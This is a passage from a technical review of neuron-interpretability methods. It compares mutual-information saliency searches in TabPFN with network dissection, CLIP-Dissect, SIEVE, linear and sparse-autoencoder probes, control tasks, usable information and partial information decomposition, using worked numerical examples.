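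The TabPFN studies define their populations, but undersampling makes them very different from the hospital's actual patients. A neuron's best diagnosis may well change with the share of visits that end in death, as Wilam's results changed with the mix of code. The difference between two independent draws of visits would provide a noise unit for the TabPFN search, and only larger differences would need explaining.

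### Coordinates, blocks and context

The search also assumes that it makes sense to label a single coordinate of TabPFN, which is doubtful for layer outputs. Neither sparse probing baseline tests this assumption, because the probes select from the same coordinates. Searching the hidden units of TabPFN's MLPs instead would avoid the problem, as Wilam's choice of MLP units does.

The 192 coordinates per layer are also only part of the network's representation of a visit. According to Gupta and colleagues, TabPFN-2.5 divides each case into blocks of features and adds a block for the label, and each block has its own vector of 192 numbers. A table with 64 features becomes 44 blocks under their rule for regression tasks. A search with 192 columns per layer can use only one of these vectors or a combination of them, such as their average. A neuron for a diagnosis could therefore exist in a block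 that the search did not cover.

An image classifier always produces the same activations for the same photograph, but TabPFN's activations for a patient also depend on the other cases in the input. Neuron 113 might therefore respond differently to the same patient if the input contained a different set of visits.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues gives good reason to test whether a neuron keeps its label when the surrounding cases change. They gave TabPFN-2.5 a synthetic task with the formula y = a·b + c and looked for a direction in its activations that represented the multiplication. To find it, they averaged the difference in activations between cases with and without the product term. Adding this direction to the activations of new cases had almost no effect on the predictions, although the directions from two separate sets of cases were fairly similar (cosine similarity 0.71).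 Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the way TabPFN works out each task afresh from the cases in its input. They tested only one task and one way of finding a direction, so single neurons could behave differently.

They also call the network's representation "highly distributed", which would count against the search for single neurons. Their evidence is weak. They replaced a layer's entire output in a disrupted run with its output from a normal run, and the prediction recovered almost completely at every layer. It would recover however the network arranged its information, because everything after that layer depends on the output they restored. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a network that uses one coordinate per concept from one that spreads each concept across all 192.

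### Other networks and other searches

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of either search or applied the two measures to a different network. Gupta and colleagues cite the January study as correlational evidence and as motivation for their own experiments, but they study attention heads and don't test any neuron from the search, including neuron 113.

A separate study, *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026), used probes on TabPFN's hidden representations and found evidence of regression coefficients, intermediate results of calculations and, even in early layers, the final answer. This supports the idea that TabPFN contains interpretable information, but doesn't show that single coordinates carry it.

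*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) takes a different approach to searching a network. Its method, CUTTIE, starts with groups of neurons and works down:

1. Group the neurons of a layer into a tree, so that neurons with strongly correlated activations share a branch.
2. On new data, test whether the whole layer carries information about the outcome that the network predicts.
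3. If it does, test each of its two branches. A branch passes only if it adds information beyond what the rest of the layer provides.
4. Continue down every branch that passes, with a stricter threshold for smaller groups, until no more groups pass.

In a layer of 192 neurons, the overall threshold of 5% would become 1.25% for a group of 48 neurons and 0.026% for a single neuron. As long as each test is valid, the chance of any false alarm in the layer stays below 5%.

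This approach handles near-copies better than a search of single neurons. Two almost identical neurons both fail on their own because neither adds anything to the other, but they can pass as a group. The study applied CUTTIE to a convolutional network that predicts from DNA sequences which parts of the genome are accessible in different cell types of zebrafish embryos. Some of the groups that passed included neurons that respond to known regulatory motifs, short DNA patterns that proteins recognise.

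CUTTIE first tests whether neurons carry information about the network's prediction target, then identifies the concept from the parts of the input that activate them. To use it on the hospital data, one could replace the target with a diagnosis. A single coordinate that passed the test would then add information about the diagnosis beyond what the other 191 coordinates in its layer provide, which neither saliency nor selectivity can establish.

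## Comparison with network dissection

Before saliency and selectivity, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) searched whole image classifiers for neurons that match human concepts. It used overlap rather than mutual information, measuring how much of the image regions where a neuron is most active coincide with the regions that people have labelled "boat", "water" and so on.

### How network dissection labels a neuron

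A neuron here is a convolutional unit. It applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its output is a small grid of activations, called the activation map, instead of one number. Bau and colleagues tested each unit against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The labels come from Broden, a collection they assembled from five image datasets. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

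The procedure has six steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. This is its threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest ones.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
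5. For each concept, count the pixels in the whole dataset that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

A cut-off of 0.04 sounds very low, since it allows 24 mismatched pixels for every one that matches. The ResNet units that Bau and colleagues show as examples on their project page have IoUs of only 0.09 to 0.29. But the fixed threshold keeps IoU low even for good detectors. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.1. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't reach the cut-off at all, and neither can one that covers less than 0.02%. (These limits are approximate, because step 5 leaves out images without labels of the concept's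 kind.)

An unrelated unit and concept would have an IoU of at most about 0.005, so the cut-off is at least eight times the level expected by chance. But the cut-off isn't a significance test. Some unrelated pairs could still pass it by chance, because a layer with 256 units has 306,432 pairs of units and concepts, and some concepts appear in as few as 10 images.

### What the early searches found

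Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting how many different concepts had a detector in a layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Changing the IoU cut-off changed the counts but not this order. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add significantly more concepts. Batch normalisation lowered the count, as it did the class selectivity index in experiments by Morcos and colleagues.

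They also tested whether single units match concepts better than random combinations of units do. Randomly rotating the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. This is much stronger evidence for meaningful units than de Varda and colleagues found for the coordinates of language models. It concerns one layer of one image classifier, so it doesn't settle whether TabPFN's units are meaningful.

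To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image patches that most activated each unit and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They limited the comparison to units for which people had agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had too few words for simple visual patterns.

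### Overlap and information on the same photographs

We can also calculate IoU for whole photographs. The on/off neuron from the boat example is on for 170 photographs, including 80 of the 100 that show a boat. Its IoU with "boat" is 80 / (170 + 100 − 80) = 0.42, and its IoU with "water" is 1. Mutual information divided by the label's entropy is 0.35 for "boat" and 1 for "water", so the two measures roughly agree.

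IoU and mutual information give different results for a neuron with the opposite firing pattern, which is on for the 830 photographs without water. Only 20 of these show a boat, so the neuron's IoU is 20 / 910 = 0.02 with "boat" and 0 with "water". Its mutual information is still 0.163 bits for boats and 0.658 bits for water, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether the neuron turns on or off for a concept. Network dissection would never label this a water neuron, and it would also miss a TabPFN coordinate that a diagnosis lowers.

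Irrelevant inputs also affect the measures differently. If we add 9,000 photographs with neither boats nor water, the original neuron's IoU with "boat" stays at 0.42. Its mutual information falls from 0.163 to 0.043 bits because boats are now rarer, while the normalised value rises from 0.35 to 0.53. IoU is therefore easier to compare between datasets that differ only in how many irrelevant images they contain.

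However, IoU depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the neuron has graded activations and the 170 water photographs produce its highest ones. A 0.5% threshold applied to whole photographs marks only five, all containing water. The IoU is 5/170 = 0.03, so a perfect water neuron fails the cut-off. If all five also show a boat, which has about a 2% chance, the IoU with "boat" is 5/100 = 0.05, and the neuron counts as a boat detector. A mutual information estimate with ten equal bins still gives 0.570 bits for water.

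| | Mutual information | IoU in network dissection |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Needs none, although some estimators need bins | Depends on a fixed threshold |
| Direction | Gives a reversed neuron the same score | Counts only high activations |
| Location in the image | Discards it when labels apply to whole inputs | Keeps it when labels mark pixels |
| Graded activity | Keeps differences over the whole range | Treats all activations above the threshold alike |
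| Inputs with neither activity nor concept | Includes them | Ignores them |

The best reason to prefer network dissection for images is that it takes into account where a neuron is active. In a photograph of a boat on a lake, a water neuron should be active around the hull and a boat neuron on it. With pixel labels, the water neuron's IoU with "boat" would drop from 0.42 to nearly zero, even though most boats are on water. The two neurons are harder to tell apart in deep layers, where the activation maps are coarse and each position responds to a large part of the image.

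This advantage comes more from the labels than from IoU. We could also calculate mutual information with one row per pixel instead of one per photograph, as long as the permutation test shuffles whole photographs to keep neighbouring pixels together. Hospital visits have no equivalent of pixel locations for either measure to use.

### From fixed labels to descriptions

Network dissection can only assign labels from its list. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended it to logical combinations of concepts, which they called compositional explanations. Suppose a neuron is on for the 170 water photographs and for 130 others that show forests. Its IoU is 0.57 with "water" and 0.43 with "forest", but 1 with "water or forest". But allowing longer formulas can only raise the best IoU, so some of the improvement will be due to chance. Combined labels could also go into the table for saliency and selectivity,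 but they would lower the selectivity of their parts, as nested concepts do.

Other methods produce names without a fixed list of labelled regions, and some of them use *pointwise* mutual information. For a neuron being on and a description d, this is

pmi = log₂ p(d | on) − log₂ p(d),

which measures how much more common the description is when the neuron is on than in general. Ordinary mutual information is the average of such terms over all combinations of neuron and label, weighted by how often each occurs. The on/off neuron and "boat" have four combinations:

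| | Share of photographs | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron on, boat | 0.08 | 2.23 bits |
| Neuron on, no boat | 0.09 | −0.77 bits |
| Neuron off, boat | 0.02 | −2.05 bits |
| Neuron off, no boat | 0.81 | 0.12 bits |

The weighted average is again 0.163 bits. A method that names neurons by pointwise mutual information uses only the first row, so it favours very specific names. "Water" gets 2.56 bits, but so does "yellow kayak" if the photographs contain just one yellow kayak and it is on water. The neuron's ordinary mutual information with "yellow kayak" is only 0.003 bits.

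*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) uses this quantity in MILAN, a method that describes each neuron with a phrase. MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where its activation is in the top 1%. A captioning model estimates how likely a person is to describe these regions with a given phrase, and a language model estimates how common the phrase is in descriptions of neurons generally. Both models were trained on descriptions that three people wrote for each of 20,000 neurons.

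MILAN multiplies the second term, log p(d), by a weight λ of 0.2. Hernandez and colleagues added the weight because the full term discouraged common words such as "the" and produced awkward phrases. The weight also helps in the kayak example, where "yellow kayak" scores −5.42, below "boat" at −0.42 and "water" at 0.51, if we take p(d | on) to be the share of active photographs that fit the description.

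On networks that MILAN had not seen in training, its phrases matched human descriptions better than network dissection's labels did. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on a measure of text similarity, and network dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. But the captioning model scored 0.27 to 0.34 without the mutual information term, so most of the improvement came from free-form captions. The human descriptions were also based on only the most activating images, so they could miss the same things as MILAN.

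*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without using human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well each image fits each of 20,000 common English words. It then averages the neuron's activation over all positions in each image, which discards location, and chooses a word by weighted pointwise mutual information. In Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version, an image can belong partly to the neuron's set of highly activating images.

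CLIP-Dissect was tested on output neurons, whose correct names are the classes they stand for. In a network that recognises places, it found the exact name for 58% of 267 output neurons, while network dissection found it for 44% using the same images and candidate names. The names of hidden neurons are harder to verify. In a sample of 500, people judged about two thirds of the descriptions to be a good match.

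The best word for a neuron can still describe it poorly, just as the neuron with the highest surprisal may be unrelated to the concept. When Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers in *From Colors to Classes*, they therefore kept only neurons that scored above their layer's average. This left about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons per layer. The names shifted from colours and textures in early layers to objects and animals in late ones. The share of named neurons doesn't measure how interpretable a layer is, because a threshold at the average removes many neurons from any layer.

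### Testing the scores with damaged labels

With so many ways to score a name, it would help to know which ones can distinguish a correct name from one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores with two simple checks. They start with the correct labels for a neuron and damage them:

- **Missing labels.** They randomly remove half of the positive labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets.
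- **Extra labels.** They add as many false positive labels as there were correct ones, which imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal".

A good score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in each test. It had to do so both on average across eight sets of real neurons and on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. Five scores passed: IoU, the F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1 score always ranks names in the same order as IoU, so there are only four different options.

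Oikarinen and colleagues did not test plain mutual information, but we can work out both tests for the water neuron. Removing half the labels leaves 85 water photographs with a label. The label's entropy is then 0.420 bits, which falls to 0.170 once we know the neuron's state, so the mutual information is 0.250 bits. If we instead add 170 false labels to the original ones, the entropy is 0.925 bits, which falls to 0.607, so the mutual information is 0.318 bits. The table compares mutual information with other scores.

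| Score for the water neuron | Correct labels | Half removed | As many false ones added | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.658 bits | 0.250 bits | 0.318 bits | Not tested |
| The same, divided by the label's entropy | 1 | 0.59 | 0.34 | Not tested |
| Surprisal, if no other neuron does as well | 7.74 | 7.74 | 7.74 | Not tested |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes |
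| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | Passes |
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | Fails with missing labels |
| Share of active photographs with the label | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | Fails with extra labels |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 | Fails both |

Surprisal performs poorly here because the water neuron remains the best in the network even when the labels are half wrong. Most human evaluations, including the one by Bau and colleagues, measure the share of photographs activating the neuron that have the label. This measure can't show that a name is too broad, because people see only images that activate the neuron.

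Accuracy and the difference in means drop clearly in this example, but both measures still fail because the study includes much rarer concepts. For a concept in one of 10,000 photographs, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by only 0.00005. Plain mutual information has the same problem, as it starts at 0.0015 bits and drops by 0.0008 in the first test and 0.0002 in the second, both less than the required 0.001. Dividing by the label's entropy solves this in practice, because the drops become 0.13 and 0.54. The April version of saliency should therefore pass on perfect neurons if it uses this divisor, although nobody appears to have tested it on real neurons.

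Weighted pointwise mutual information gave an inconclusive result because it passed with some settings and failed with others. For the water neuron, removing half the labels lowers the score by 1 − λ bits, and doubling the number of labels by adding false ones lowers it by λ bits. The score therefore fails the first test when λ = 1 and the second when λ = 0.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Some results were also weaker than the averages. For the output neurons of one network, IoU fell on only 57% when labels were missing. In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known names, most of them output neurons, and checked whether each score ranked correct names above wrong ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU. The researchers suspect that IoU loses useful information by reducing activations to on or off. Mutual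 information can keep that information, so it might do better than IoU, but this is untested.

Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, at 0.87, but it depends on a neuron's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation in one network made cosine similarity nearly useless. Correlation doesn't have this problem and also shows the direction of a response, so it is useful alongside saliency. For boats, the correlation is 0.56 for the on/off neuron and −0.56 for its opposite.

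### Checking names on generated images

All these scores depend on the available images, so another way to check a neuron's name is to test it on newly generated images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SIEVE. SIEVE first selects neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one. For each neuron, it then groups the most activating image patches by similarity and uses a model such as CLIP to propose names for each group, so a neuron can have several names. Finally, it generates images of each proposed concept and measures how many of these images strongly activate the neuron.

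For one neuron in ResNet-18, the proposed names included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Its activation rate was 26% for pictures of the first and 98% for pictures of the second, so the first name was probably wrong. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for names from SIEVE, 55% to 58% for CLIP-Dissect, 46% for MILAN and 45% for network dissection.

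Part of this lead is automatic, because SIEVE uses the activation rate to discard bad names and Ji and colleagues then compare the methods by the same rate. On output neurons, where the correct names are known, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect performed almost equally well. A high activation rate also can't show that a name is too narrow. For example, "yellow kayaks on a lake" would be too narrow a name for the water neuron, but pictures matching it would activate the neuron every time.

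Generated pictures also might not reveal that the neuron responds to water instead of boats. Image generators usually put boats on water, as photographers do. If the generated pictures resembled the 100 boat photographs in the example, "boat" would have an activation rate of 80%, higher than the average for any of the earlier methods. Pictures of boats on trailers would be a much better check.

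## Comparison with linear probes

In network dissection, a researcher starts from a neuron and looks for a concept that fits it, whereas in linear probing, the researcher starts from a concept and tries to predict it from the activations. The probe is a small classifier, separate from the network. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the sum z into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the network unchanged. If the probe then predicts the concept on new inputs, the activations carry information about it.

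A probe can use a whole layer, a few neurons (a sparse probe, like the baselines in the TabPFN searches) or a single neuron. A single-neuron probe is the most similar to saliency, and the two are mathematically related.

### From a probe's loss to mutual information

The usual measure of a probe's errors is its cross-entropy. For each photograph, take the probability q that the probe gave to the correct label, compute −log₂ q, and average over all photographs. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this average into two parts:

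cross-entropy = H(label | neuron) + D.

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for somebody who knows the true probabilities. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, averaged over activations. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe always outputs the true probability. Subtracting both sides from the label's entropy gives

H(label) − cross-entropy = I(neuron; label) − D ≤ I(neuron; label).

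Every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information. The true probability of "boat" is 0.471 when the on/off neuron is on and 0.024 when it is off. A logistic probe with a weight of 3.58 and a constant of −3.70 outputs these values. The table compares it with three worse probes.

| Probability of a boat if on | If off | Cross-entropy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.471 | 0.024 | 0.306 bits | 0.163 bits |
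| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.424 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.744 bits | −0.275 bits |

The overconfident probe in the last row predicts the concept worse than a baseline that ignores the neuron, even though the neuron carries 0.163 bits of information about the concept. A low bound can therefore result from either a poor probe or an uninformative neuron.

Accuracy would miss the association altogether, because the best guess is "no boat" whether the neuron is on or off.

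The bound holds for the population, so researchers have to measure cross-entropy on photographs the probe did not see in training. Otherwise, a flexible probe could memorise the labels and appear to find information that isn't there. The probe's estimate from unseen photographs is too low on average, while an uncorrected binned estimate is too high. If the two roughly agree, the true value probably lies nearby.

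### A signal in the middle of the range

A logistic probe on one neuron can only output a probability that steadily rises or steadily falls with the activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 0 for the 170 water photographs, near −1 for 415 others and near +1 for the remaining 415. Its mutual information with "water" is the full 0.658 bits, and an estimate with ten equal-occupancy bins gives 0.54 bits.

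The best logistic probe for this neuron has a weight of zero. A positive weight would improve its predictions for the photographs at −1 but worsen them by more for those at +1, and a negative weight would do the reverse. The probe therefore outputs 0.17 for every photograph, and its lower bound is 0 bits. The difference in means and the correlation are also zero. Adding the squared activation as a second input would fix this, but only a researcher who suspected such a pattern would think to add it.

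This is the clearest advantage of saliency over a one-neuron probe. How often it matters depends on how common such neurons are.

### Choosing neurons for a sparse probe

A sparse probe may use at most k neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples to choose from, so researchers usually score each neuron separately and keep the k best. Mutual information was one such scoring rule long before Knauer and Rodner based saliency on it.

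In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared several rules for choosing neurons in seven Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and are small and old by today's standards. They recorded MLP neurons after the nonlinearity, chose up to eight by each rule, and trained a logistic probe on those. The table gives the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on new data, averaged over models and features, using the best layer for each.

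| How the neurons were chosen | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information (nearest neighbours) | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 s |

When choosing a single neuron, mutual information did no better than the difference in means and took about a hundred times as long. But it had little chance to do better in this comparison. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means. In the biggest model, whose layers have 16,384 neurons, this removed 15 out of every 16, including any that signalled a feature by middling values. Those neurons would have scored badly anyway, because the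 final evaluation used a linear probe. The result shows that mutual information is a slow way to find neurons that a linear classifier can use, but not whether it can find neurons that a linear classifier would miss.

With eight neurons, the two rules at the bottom of the table outperform the others. They choose neurons for their combined contribution, while the other rules score each neuron separately and may pick eight that carry redundant information.

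Sparse probes can also show that a concept is not confined to a few neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false factual statements, sparse probes did poorly. Performance kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

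If single neurons mix several concepts, a probe might do better with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are meant to separate those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose mean activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

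They imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. Adding autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered the average result, although the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks. Autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve results when training data were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. They also often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language.

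Later work has changed this picture only a little. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces autoencoders that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but improve only marginally on the 113 tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders, which imitate an MLP using many sparse features, with the original MLPs. The study kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and used them for the same kind of probing. These neurons matched or beat the transcoder's features on all eight models, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

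However, the same study found that transcoders easily captured specific two-word phrases, while no neurons in these models were dedicated to them. According to the study, a sparse probe can also be accurate even if no feature represents the concept. For example, the water neuron predicts boats fairly well.

Autoencoder features may still make a probe easier to interpret. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The probe on autoencoder features was less accurate than the one on raw residual stream activations, but it had large weights on a handful of features and almost no weight on the rest. The raw-activation probe's weights were spread over thousands of coordinates with no outliers. These residual stream coordinates are the closest counterpart to the TabPFN neurons.

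Researchers still use mutual information to choose features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks autoencoder features by the mutual information between each feature's firing and the class label, then trains probes on the top 1, 20 or 100 features.

### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag.

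They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the control task. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but its selectivity was lower, at 26.0 compared with 31.4. This may be because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

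Knauer and Rodner cite this work for their own measure, but the two selectivities have little in common. Hewitt and Liang compare a concept with random labels to test whether a probe is too powerful, whereas Knauer and Rodner compare it with other concepts to find what a neuron is specialised for. For example, a boat probe on the water neuron has an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 for boats and about 0.5 for random labels. That is a comfortable margin of 0.35, yet the neuron detects water. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

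The choice of control also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so position no longer helps predict success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in area under the curve for one model and 0.26 for the other.

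The objection applies only weakly to the mutual information of a single neuron. A ten-bin estimate has only ten shares to fit, so it can't memorise much, and the permutation test gives it the same chance to fit shuffled labels as real ones. The objection is stronger when inputs repeat. In the hospital data, the counterpart of a word is a patient with several visits. Giving each patient one random diagnosis for all their visits and recomputing saliency would show how much of a neuron's score could come from recognising the patient.

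Other researchers reject the reasoning behind control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues question penalising a probe for memorising, since knowing a language partly consists of having memorised its words. They also point out that the best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe. If it did, the probe should succeed with any representation. But a representation that identifies each word already contains any label assigned to that word, including a random tag.

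### Information that a reader can use

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic problem, which affects mutual information more than it affects probes. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on an input can increase its information about a label. A layer therefore cannot contain more information about boats than the photograph does. If every photograph produces different activations, the layer doesn't contain less either, because the activations identify the photograph. So every such layer has all 0.469 bits of information about boats, even in an untrained network.

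The same is true of a single neuron that gives each photograph a unique value, so saliency needs an estimator that treats nearby activations as similar. With ten bins, saliency measures only what someone could learn about the concept from the bin number.

Real probes fall short of the theoretical values, as Pimentel and colleagues found when they compared two representations of words in eleven languages. BERT, a language model, gives a word a different vector in each context, while fastText always gives it the same one. Because BERT's vector also identifies the word, it has at least as much information about the part of speech as fastText's. Yet in six languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish, even though each estimate came from the best of 50 probes. BERT's vectors may contain the information, but the probes couldn't extract all of it from the data available.

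Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this limitation into a definition. They first fix a family V of predictors that a reader may use, and then define

usable information = (lowest cross-entropy in V without the neuron) − (lowest cross-entropy in V with it).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V includes every possible predictor, and the lower bound on mutual information from the best one-neuron probe when V includes only logistic functions of one activation. For the neuron whose intermediate activations indicate water, it is 0.658 bits with unrestricted predictors, 0.54 bits with predictors that use the activation sorted into ten bins, and 0 bits with logistic predictors.

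Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. If the next layer computes the absolute value of that neuron's activation, the result is near 0 for water and near 1 for everything else, so a logistic probe can now extract all 0.658 bits. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so both contain the same information, but somebody who can't break the code can use only the plain text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for neural networks, where a representation can contain a lot of information about a label in a form too nonlinear for a given reader to use.

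The amount of labelled data can also limit how much information a probe extracts. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a version of mutual information that depends on the number of labelled examples and so reflects how easy the information is to extract.

In all these definitions, the researcher chooses the reader. For a study of how a network works, the natural choice is a reader like the next layer, whose units first compute weighted sums of activations. This is a good reason to use linear probes, and it means that a neuron with high saliency but no linearly usable information is worth examining further.

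### Neurons that are informative only together

Saliency and one-neuron probes can both miss a concept that depends on a combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons are each on for half of the photographs, independently of each other, and a concept applies exactly when one is on and the other is off (an "exclusive or"). If we know the state of only one neuron, the probability that the concept applies stays at 50%, so each neuron alone has 0 bits of information about the concept. Together they determine it completely, which is 1 bit.

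A search of single neurons would never find this pair. A linear probe on both neurons would also miss it, because its best output is 0.5 for every photograph. Finding it requires a nonlinear probe or an estimate of mutual information for pairs of neurons. The larger version of TabPFN has 4,608 neurons, which makes 10.6 million pairs to search.

Linear probes do find milder cases. Suppose the concept applies to half of the photographs, neuron B is 1 for a random half and 0 for the rest, and neuron A's activation is the concept (0 or 1) plus B. A is then 0 for a quarter of the photographs, 2 for another quarter and an ambiguous 1 for the rest, so it carries 0.5 bits of information about the concept. B carries 0 bits and would come last in any ranking of single neurons. But A minus B equals the concept, and a linear probe on both neurons can learn to compute this difference.

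Gurnee and colleagues found a real case in which neurons work better together. They looked for neurons that respond to the phrase "social security" but not to phrases containing only one of the two words. Many single neurons separated these almost perfectly, but in a wider sample of text the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Because these unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, the sum of just three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words in the sample. A saliency search on the narrow dataset would have given several of these neurons high scores, while a search on the wider text would have scored each of them much lower.

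Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If a network has ten identical copies of the water neuron, each has a saliency of 0.658 bits, but all ten together still have only 0.658 bits. A saliency search lists all ten as separate discoveries. A sparse probe tends to pick one and ignore the rest, which is also misleading, because silencing that neuron might have no effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and repeating the search until nothing useful is left.

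Redundancy may also grow with depth. Amjad and colleagues found that, in their networks for recognising handwritten digits, single neurons in the deeper layer had more information about the digit than those in the earlier layer. The deeper layer as a whole can't have more information than the earlier one, by the data-processing inequality, so they infer that the information in its neurons overlaps more.

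### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, separates these cases. It splits what two neurons tell about a concept into four parts: what only neuron 1 provides (U₁), what only neuron 2 provides (U₂), what either provides on its own (R, for redundant) and what only the combination provides (S, for synergistic). Ordinary mutual information gives three equations:

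- I(neuron 1; concept) = U₁ + R
- I(neuron 2; concept) = U₂ + R
- I(both neurons; concept) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

For the examples above, these equations are enough, because no part can be negative:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Both | U₁ | U₂ | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two copies of the water neuron | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0 | 0 | 0.658 | 0 |

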